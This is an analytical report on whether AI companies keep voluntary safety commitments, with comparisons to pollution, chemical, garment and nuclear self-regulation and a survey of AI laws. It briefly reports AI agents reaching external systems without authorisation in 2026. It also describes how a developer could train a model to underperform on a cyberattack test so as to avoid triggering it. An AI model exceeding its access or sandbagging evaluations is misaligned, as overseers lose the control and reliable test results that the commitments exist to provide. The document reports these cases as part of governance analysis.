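That person would still need to find out whether a report was true, which is difficult without access to the company. Embedded evaluators have that access but too little time to read everything. If an employee told them which training run to examine, even a team of six could check the claim.

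## Whether members have kept their promises

Embedded evaluators have barely started work, and most of the auditors promised under the White House Accord have not started. Most evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises therefore comes from researchers who compare those promises with what the companies later published. Voluntary programmes in other industries have longer records and better data.

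### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models with outside help, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft and marking AI-generated images and sound.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point only if the company's own publications showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 points out of 30. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

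The differences between questions were even larger than those between companies:

| What a company had to show | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares non-public information with a government | 2 |
| Its tests cover every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
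| It has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

All 16 companies earned the point for belonging to a forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute examine their models. Joining a consortium carries little risk for a company, whereas government testers may find something that delays a product.

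The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and none got full marks. The low scores matter because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. But the commitment was a poor fit for some of the 16 companies, which mostly use other developers' models and have few weights of their own to protect.

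Wang and colleagues scored public disclosure, so their scores are better read as a measure of how much outsiders could confirm than of how much the companies did. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did, and they have good reasons not to describe their security systems in detail.

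Some scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated images and sound, but only eight of the 16 companies assessed make models that produce them. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from them. The commitments were also so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of their 480 decisions.

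### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set the summit in France as the deadline, and that summit opened on 10 February 2025.

Most signatories were slow to publish their frameworks. Alaga and colleagues' *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) noted that in September 2024 only four companies had published one, and 13 of the 16 signatories had yet to do so. By 14 March 2025, about a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies with frameworks, although xAI's was only a draft. Ten of the eleven were original signatories.

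The British government had added four more signatories shortly before the summit. MLex (2025) reported the change on 7 February, three days before the deadline. Two of the four, Magic and Nvidia, have since published frameworks, while the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax have not. The position of all 20 signatories, according to METR, is as follows:

| What they published | Number | Companies |
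|---|---|---|
| A frontier safety framework | 12 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something related | 2 | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| No framework | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The total was twelve in both the March and December editions of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most recent check is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. It grades nine leading developers, seven of which signed at Seoul. Five of the seven had published a framework, but Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not, almost 16 months after the deadline.

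The deadline seems to have prompted companies to act shortly before or soon after it passed, but to have had little effect later. Companies that missed it faced no obvious penalty and no second deadline. Mistral may have written a framework for European regulators, since the EU code of practice requires one from signatories with the most capable models, but that would not fulfil a promise to publish one.

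California's law on frontier AI now requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking it. A new framework may therefore reflect the law more than the promise made at Seoul.

The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline and concluded that most of the 16 original signatories had not fully kept the promise. It included Meta among them, although METR counts Meta's framework as published. Both judgements can be right, because a company can publish a framework on time but omit some of what it promised to include.

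### What the frameworks contain

The frameworks only partly reflect the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy models that exceed a company's own risk threshold. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Six of the 20 companies that made the promise had published frameworks with both kinds of conditions: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's framework had neither.

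The Future of Life Institute found that four of those six, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. It did not assess G42 or Microsoft. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the finding as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. That fairly describes the pause pledges, but the same companies also expanded other parts of their frameworks, though writing down more risks costs much less than stopping a profitable project. Google, for example, added sections on manipulation and on models that it uses internally.

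Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve texts against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. The scores are low partly because the researchers, most of them from SaferAI, chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. They therefore also calculated that a company matching the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying what their competitors already do.

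Many of the lost points came from escape clauses such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, although banks have long done this and it requires no new science.

The ratings broadly agree with the Future of Life Institute's, as the table shows for the five developers that both assessed.

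| Developer | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The agreement is less reassuring because the Institute's seven reviewers, though they gave their own grades, used indicators developed by SaferAI and some evidence it had collected. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third in SaferAI's ranking with 24 percent. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it scored G42 too generously.

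Like other scorecards, both ratings depend on what companies write about themselves. In the Institute's survey, Anthropic and Meta described their frameworks as substantially implemented, but nobody outside the companies had verified this.

xAI's case shows how a company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds. xAI had also committed to sharing the results of its safety tests, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

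### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google faced a similar complaint in 2025. On 25 March it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. It published a short card on 16 April and a longer technical report at the end of that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI organised.

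Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside experts had tested the model. It had earlier said that the card was missing because the March version was experimental, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available.

The Seoul text does not settle the dispute, because it sets no deadline for reporting on a new model. It includes only a promise to be open about how companies assess risks and whether governments or other outsiders take part, so Google can argue that it was never late. Its critics have the better argument about the purpose of the promise, because a safety report is most useful before people start using a model, and people were already using this one. If labelling a model "experimental" is enough to postpone its report, any developer can do the same. A sentence in the Seoul text requiring a report by the day the public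 can first use a model would have prevented most of the disagreement.

### Why members can look better than they are

A company may promise what it already intended to do, so even a perfect record would not prove that a promise changed anything. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the first seven White House signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices fitted the commitments better.

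This is an example of selection bias, which arises when those who join a programme already differ from those who stay out. Suppose there are 100 equally polluting factories. Forty have begun to replace old equipment, so their pollution is falling by 10 percent a year, while pollution at the other 60 is falling by 2 percent. A voluntary programme then starts but has no effect on any of the factories.

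| | Factories improving by 10% | Factories improving by 2% | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 30 | 10 | 8% |
| Non-members | 10 | 50 | 3.3% |

The organisers can truthfully announce that members improve more than twice as fast as non-members, although every factory would have improved just as fast without the organisers.

The bias can also hide a real effect. Suppose the programme adds two percentage points to each member's improvement, but mainly attracts factories whose owners want to improve their reputation. Ten of the fast improvers and 30 of the slow ones join. Members and non-members then both improve by 6 percent on average, so a simple comparison would show no effect.

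Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing members with similar non-members, or each factory with its own earlier trend. This requires several years of data from before the programme, including data on factories that never joined. Such data are scarce for AI safety but exist for pollution, because American law has required many factories to report their toxic releases every year since 1987.

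### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency launched the 33/50 programme in February 1991 to cut releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. Participation was voluntary, and the agency could not punish a company for missing its goal. Like a time-limited coalition, the programme had fixed target dates and no power to compel, but the agency ran it, and civil society organisations had no share in its decisions.

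The agency invited thousands of companies, and about 1,300 joined, a minority that included many large polluters. Each participant chose its own goal, while the 33 and 50 percent targets applied to the national total. The country passed the 50 percent target in 1994, a year early, and the reduction had reached about 55 percent by 1995.

Much of that reduction can't be due to the programme. It includes cuts made in 1989 and 1990, before the agency had invited anybody, and cuts by companies that never joined. Two of the 17 chemicals also damage the ozone layer, and the government was already phasing them out by law.

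Economists who tried to isolate the programme's effect have disagreed:

- Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies. They found that joining reduced releases between 1991 and 1993, even after they allowed for differences between companies that joined and companies that did not.
- Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?*, left out the two ozone-damaging chemicals. She found reductions in some industries, such as paper and fabricated metals, but not in the chemical industry.
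- Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, concluded that the fall in participants' releases mostly continued a trend that was already under way.
- Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, again found that participation reduced pollution.

The 33/50 programme may well have helped some companies, but its headline number is a poor measure of how much. The programme had measurable targets, over a thousand participants and yearly data on both members and non-members, yet there is still no agreement on what it achieved. This is a reason to be cautious about claims for AI coalitions.

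### Responsible Care and programmes like it

The American chemical industry's trade association introduced Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt the association's codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. For more than a decade, the programme had no compulsory outside checks and no explicit penalties. It was also an arrangement among companies and had no end date, so it can show how a rule works without enforcement but not the effect of an end date.

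King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government data on toxic releases to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Members tended to pollute more than similar non-members, and they improved more slowly after the programme began. King and Lenox concluded that some companies had probably used their membership as cover. The members' higher initial pollution does not explain their slower progress, since dirty plants usually have more cheap improvements left to make.

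Later research with more years of data found mixed results. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that participation cut the likelihood of accidents by more than half.

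The difference makes sense if companies mainly keep promises that also serve their own interests. An explosion destroys a company's equipment, injures its staff and stops production, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. Members of an AI coalition might likewise take good care to prevent theft of their own models, but much less care to prevent those models from being used in cyberattacks on hospitals.

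The association later made outside certification compulsory. The certification covers a company's management system and sets no limit on emissions, so even an honest certifier could approve a company whose pollution was rising. ISO 14001 also relies on outside certifiers and covers management systems, but it has a better record, at least on compliance with government regulations. The comparison is only suggestive, because companies chose which programme to join.

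Darnall and Sides (2008) pooled the results of earlier studies in *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* and found that, on average, non-participants improved their environmental performance by about 8 percent more than participants did. In programmes where participants monitored themselves, the gap was about 25 percent. This counts against self-reporting, although the size of the gap also depends on who joins. A programme without outside checks is especially attractive to a company that wants a good reputation but has no plans to change.

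Lenox and Nash (2003) found some support for this explanation in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, which compares programmes run by four trade associations. Responsible Care attracted companies that polluted more than the industry average, while a forestry programme that could expel members attracted companies that polluted less. A coalition's rules may therefore affect its results by changing which companies want to join, even before any member has complied with them.

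### Which promises companies keep

Companies are most likely to keep a promise that takes little effort, has a deadline, and can be seen to be kept or broken. The promise to publish a framework met all three conditions, and 12 of 20 signatories kept it, most of them around the deadline. That is a respectable result for a promise that nobody could enforce, but eight signatories did not keep it, including Mistral, one of Europe's leading developers.

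Companies keep visible promises less reliably when the promises require continuing work. After someone made an unauthorized change in 2025 to the instructions that guide its Grok chatbot, xAI published the instructions and promised to update them regularly. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that the last update was from December. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2024 and has kept publishing its instructions for each new model, except for the parts that describe the model's tools. A coalition could address this problem by setting a series of deadlines for each continuing duty.

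Outsiders find it hardest to judge promises that companies carry out in private. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had shared information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it did not disclose which companies had shared what. The claim may be true, and it is reasonable to keep a flaw secret if attackers could use it. The Forum could still publish how many warnings each member had sent.

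Promises of access tend to go wrong when nobody has set the terms. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given the British institute the pre-release access agreed at Bletchley. Some gave it later. Without an agreed date or definition of "access", it is hard to say whether they had broken the promise or were just slow to keep it.

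The pledge to stop a dangerous model has the worst record so far, and keeping it would hurt a developer most. Four leading companies weakened it while competition was growing. But four companies are a small sample, and the pledges have existed for only a few years.

There is least evidence on whether any of these promises made AI safer. The studies of AI companies describe what signatories published, and none compares similar signatories and non-signatories before and after a promise. A public record of incidents at every large developer, whether or not it had signed anything, would make that comparison possible. The EU code and California's law require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. California plans to publish summaries, but they will be anonymised, so readers will not be able to tell whether the companies that made promises had fewer incidents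 than the rest.

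## Where unenforced standards fail and what can replace enforcement

A voluntary standard can fail in at least four ways. An important competitor may not join, a member may rewrite its promise when it becomes hard to keep, a member may follow the wording but not the purpose, or lawmakers may put off a law because a pledge exists. A coalition can partly remedy each failure itself, but the stronger remedies depend on outsiders such as courts, regulators, insurers or customers.

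In 2026, AI agents from several companies that had signed safety pledges reached external systems without authorisation, and nobody knows whether enforcement would have prevented this.

### A competitor outside the coalition

Developers have a reason to stay out of a coalition and free-ride, but how much harm this does depends on the kind of risk. Suppose six developers each have a 2 percent chance per year of a serious accident with their own AI agents. The chance of at least one accident in a year is about 11 percent. If five of them adopt a precaution that cuts their own risk to 0.5 percent, that chance falls to about 4 percent, even though the sixth has changed nothing.

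Misuse is different because attackers can choose their model. If five developers install strong safeguards and a sixth has an equally capable model without them, attackers will use the sixth developer's model. DeepSeek, for example, signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the Paris Call, and it publishes the weights of its main models, so anyone can run a copy and try to remove the safeguards. It did sign the Chinese industry alliance's commitments, but those don't prevent this either.

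A careless outsider can also change what members are willing to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. This argument could still be right even though it suits a company that wants to keep competing.

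A coalition can start with precautions that work even if nobody else takes them, such as a company monitoring its own agents. Promises that could lose a company customers, such as holding back a dangerous model, could take effect only once every developer with a comparable model has signed. That would protect early signatories, but it would also let a single developer block the promise by refusing to sign. Overcoming that refusal takes somebody with power over the developer. For instance, Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice, but it still has to obey the AI Act if it wants to sell its models in Europe.

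### A promise that its author can rewrite

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company would need before its models reached them. Many readers understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026.

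In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- Governments had acted slowly and had turned their attention to competitiveness and economic growth.
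- One company may be unable to provide the safeguards that later models would need. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible, and will probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the old promise by defining the future safeguards to be easy to achieve. It rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the policy's intent.

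The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing protections and must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also sets itself public, nonbinding safety goals. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the model is safe. It also promises a delay if all its close competitors can make such a case and Anthropic has not matched them.

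Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote made an exception in case competitors were careless. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the main change is that Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards that it will strengthen if others are careful, instead of strong ones that it could relax if others were careless.

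The starting point matters if several developers copy the policy. Two developers that both follow the old rule begin with strong safeguards, and neither gives the other a reason to relax them. If both follow the new rule, each waits for evidence that the other is careful. They may wait indefinitely, even if each would prefer that both adopt strong safeguards.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had passed a threshold, since that could have forced a pause. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he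 argues that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and now relies on arguments it finds reasonable.

Anthropic's reasoning about competitors is plausible, but the company acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while the rest race ahead, has not yet arisen. Anthropic changed its promise before keeping it required a sacrifice, so nobody will learn whether the company would have kept it.

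Anthropic still slowed down after dropping the pledge. In November 2026, Dario Amodei said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The delay is encouraging, but competitors could not have counted on it in advance, and developers exchange promises mainly so that they can count on one another.

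Anthropic's board must consult a trust that the company set up before changing the policy, but it doesn't need any outsider's consent. Anthropic published three more versions between April and the end of May. A coalition could make such changes harder by requiring members to announce any weakening 90 days ahead and to let an outside evaluator comment on it. A contract would go further, because a company cannot change it without the other side's agreement.

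### The wording without the purpose

A company can also leave a promise in place and change what counts as keeping it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic revised its ASL-3 security standard, which set out the attackers it had to guard against. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The revised one excluded every insider under a state's control, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for themselves, so the company no longer had to show that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing a model. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had activated its ASL-3 protections for a new model.

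Anthropic explains the revision in the policy's changelog. Its main concern was that many people would gain access to a model without working safeguards, which was more likely to happen if someone found a way around the safeguards than if someone stole the model. Few employees could steal a model anyway. This may be a good reason, and Anthropic published the change, but anyone who had read only the earlier version would have overestimated the company's security against its own staff.

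More precise wording does not fully solve this problem. The Harbour Group's rule applies only when a model does clearly better on the group's cyberattack tasks. A developer could train its next model to do badly on those tasks, leave its other hacking skills intact and skip the test without breaking the rule.

The coalition could write a standard's purpose into its text, for example that outsiders should learn how dangerous a model is before anyone can buy it. The tester, not the developer, would then decide whether an unusual case defeats that purpose. A member that changes a definition could report its results under both the old and new definitions for a year. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to state which insiders its security could and could not stop.

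### Pledges that postpone laws

Companies sometimes regulate themselves so that governments won't. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so companies can prevent a campaign by voluntarily doing just enough that the public no longer finds one worthwhile. Their data on toxic releases from American factories fit the theory. Companies cut pollution more where more people belonged to conservation groups, which made the threat of new rules greater.

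For example, suppose a strict AI law would be worth 8 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 3, for a net gain of 5. If developers voluntarily take precautions worth slightly more than 5, the law would add less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public does slightly better than it would have with the law, and the developers avoid the stricter rules. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which everyone gains from such a bargain.

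The bargain fails if the developers promise 5 and deliver 2. The public then gives up a campaign worth 5 for precautions worth 2, and may not find out for years. A pledge that outsiders cannot check is therefore more likely than a checkable one to do harm by delaying a law.

The American federal government has mostly relied on voluntary safeguards, including the White House Accord. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered onerous, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). The administration justified the order by the need to compete with China, and it might have opposed regulation just as firmly if no company had signed a pledge.

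A weak law can also forestall a strong one. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and could have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Six weeks later, Amodei published an outline that would let the government block unsafe models. It also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The outline was much stronger than the draft, but lawmakers would be unwise to rely on any one developer to keep improving its proposals.

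Voluntary practice has also become law. California, New York and the EU code of practice all now call for developers to write frameworks like the one Anthropic introduced in 2023. Anthropic claims some of the credit, and Williams and Freund agree that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for these rules. The June 2026 draft of a federal law appears to draw in turn on the laws of California, New York and Illinois (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

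Legislators like to copy practices that already work, and companies that already follow them have a reason to want the same duty for their competitors. But copying limits what the law demands. The state laws mainly require documents that the leading developers were already writing, and largely let each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

A time-limited coalition may be less likely than a permanent one to delay a law, because legislators who know that a standard will lapse in 24 months can't easily treat the matter as settled. The coalition can add to the pressure on them to legislate by publishing its test in a form that a parliament could adopt.

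### Two agreements for Bangladesh's garment factories

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Foreign clothing brands responded by forming two coalitions to inspect factories and get them repaired. Both were to last five years, and neither had governments as members.

| | Bangladesh Accord | Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety |
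|---|---|---|
| Formed | May 2013 | July 2013 |
| Companies | More than 200, mostly European | Fewer than 30, mostly North American |
| Role of unions | Signed the agreement and had as many seats as the companies on its steering committee | Advised, but did not sign |
| Legal force | Unions could take a company to binding arbitration | An agreement among companies, which unions could not enforce |
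| Factories covered | More than 1,600 | Roughly 700 |
| Repairs completed | About 85 percent by May 2018 | 93 percent by December 2018 |

The Accord required brands to make their suppliers carry out repairs, to help make those repairs affordable and to stop buying from factories that refused. A union that thought a brand had broken these promises could complain to the steering committee, whose neutral chair came from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then take the dispute to arbitrators. A court in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitrators' decision, because more than 170 countries have joined a treaty that requires their courts to recognise foreign arbitration awards, with narrow exceptions.

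In 2016, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague against two brands, whose names remain confidential. The unions alleged that the brands had neither made their suppliers carry out repairs on time nor helped make the repairs affordable. The arbitrators ruled in September 2017 that the cases could go ahead, and both brands settled within months. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, with $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest for a union fund to support workers.

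The arbitrators never decided whether the brands had broken the agreement, and no court had to enforce an award, because the brands settled. But a company has little reason to pay $2.3 million to settle a claim it can safely ignore. No governing authority had power over the Accord's members in this matter, yet a contract could still bind them because they knew that courts would enforce the arbitrators' decisions.

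The Alliance reported a higher repair completion rate without legal force, so the repair figures do not show that legal force made factories safer. The comparison is rough, since the Alliance's figure dates from seven months later, each programme reported its own results, and many factories supplied members of both. Both groups could threaten a factory with the loss of its customers, which probably explains much of the progress in each. Arbitration added a way to enforce the brands' own commitments.

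The Accord's contract also gave it little protection from the Bangladeshi state. After a dispute between the Accord and a factory, the country's High Court ordered the Accord to close its Dhaka office. The Accord obtained several postponements, and in 2020 a new body that included factory owners took over its work in Bangladesh.

The Harbour Group could copy the Accord by turning its standard into a contract and letting its civil society members bring claims. The contract would need to set the damages for each missed test in advance, because a civil society organisation could hardly prove a loss when a developer released an untested model that harmed nobody. The developers would also have to sign, which the garment brands did within weeks of a disaster, when journalists and activists were finding their labels in the rubble.

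The Accord bound the buyers, though the danger was in their suppliers' factories. In an AI coalition, banks, hospitals and cloud companies could similarly agree with civil society organisations to buy only models that had passed the test, without any developer having to sign. The buyers would need to design this agreement carefully, because an agreement among companies not to buy from a seller can break antitrust law.

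### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. It has no end date and no government or civil society members, but it is one of the best-known examples of competent self-regulation. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, an INPO team spends around two weeks at each plant, watching people work and rating the plant's performance. The team includes staff from other companies' plants. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but reveals them to the industry's chief executives at their meetings, so a poor rating embarrasses a company's chief executive in front of peers.

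The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Under American law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors also have to contribute, in the worst case more than $150 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer for damage to the plants requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums.

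Peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised its management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987, the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that top management was at fault, and the company's leaders soon left. INPO's warnings had much more effect once the regulator had closed the plant.

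AI developers lack much of what made the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) work. No American regulator can yet shut down a model the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor. When INPO began, most electric utilities sold power in separate territories, so a company could admit a problem to its peers without losing customers to them, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers.

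Lawmakers could recreate the shared financial risk. If every large developer had to pay part of the damage when another developer's model caused a catastrophe, each would have a strong reason to inspect its rivals and object when one neglected safety. However, careful companies would sometimes pay for damage caused by careless ones, and a company in financial trouble might take greater risks because others would share the cost.

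### Courts, customers and insurers

Some outside enforcement needs no new AI law. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, including by breaking public promises. It alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly made it public. Facebook accepted a settlement that became final in 2012 and paid no fine. The Commission later said Facebook had broken the settlement, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

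An AI developer that falsely claimed "outside testers had this model for 20 working days" would be in a similar position. A claim such as "we take safety seriously" would be much harder to disprove, so this kind of law may encourage companies to make vaguer promises. Such a law also does not stop a company from openly dropping a promise, as Anthropic did.

People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer. A court deciding whether the developer was careless may consider what careful developers normally do, so a coalition's standard could become evidence. Meeting a weak standard would not necessarily protect a developer from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most of the industry did not provide them. However, lawsuits come only after the damage, and some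 victims will not know whom to sue.

Governments can write a standard into their contracts for AI systems and stop paying a developer that breaks it. In the United States, a company that knowingly makes a false claim to get federal money may have to pay three times the government's loss. An employee who exposes the fraud can receive part of what the government recovers, which would give whistleblowers at AI companies some financial protection.

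Insurers could also require developers to meet a coalition's standard, as the nuclear insurer requires INPO membership. But they would need a way to judge which developers are riskier, and they have few large AI accidents to learn from.

### Private overseers with a public licence

A more ambitious idea is to reward developers with protection from liability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments license private bodies to oversee frontier developers. Developers could choose whether to take part. If a private body certified that a developer met a high standard of care, victims could not sue that developer under tort law for harm caused by customers who misused its models.

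Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough, so he would let several private bodies compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Each body would oversee whole companies, including their internal models and working practices, because models change too often for rules about individual ones to work well. Like a voluntary coalition, his proposal lets developers choose, but the government would decide who may oversee them.

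The reward would be a club benefit, and a developer facing large lawsuits might value it more than any reputation for safety. But the reward also makes the plan risky. Private overseers that compete for clients have a reason to be lenient, like auditors paid by the companies they audit. If a lenient overseer certified a careless developer, victims would also lose one of the few ways to hold that developer to account. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and the plan would depend heavily on how well the government used its power to withdraw licences. It remains a proposal, which Ball made before joining OpenAI, a company that would benefit from such protection.

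### Laws in force and laws proposed

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. |
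| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Makes large developers publish a safety framework and notify the state of critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's law |
| Illinois law | Passed, with audits from 2028 | Adds a yearly independent audit of compliance |
| Australian AI standards | Announced, no bill yet | Would create six duties and a regulator |
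| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | Would put government evaluators inside AI companies |
| MONITOR Act (US) | Proposed on 3 December 2026 | Would require a licence before a company releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Introduced in July 2026, since revised | Would require reviews by independent organisations |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Introduced in July 2026, in committee | Would let the government order a slowdown or shutdown |

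Current laws rely heavily on what companies write. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check them. It defends this approach as a way to collect evidence before legislators commit to detailed rules, but acknowledges that California needs better evaluators and fuller incident reports.

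California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework. This makes some of the company's promises legally binding, but the company still chooses what to promise. Anthropic, for example, meets its legal obligations through a separate compliance document, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A developer can therefore keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces, although it may still be penalized for lying about them.

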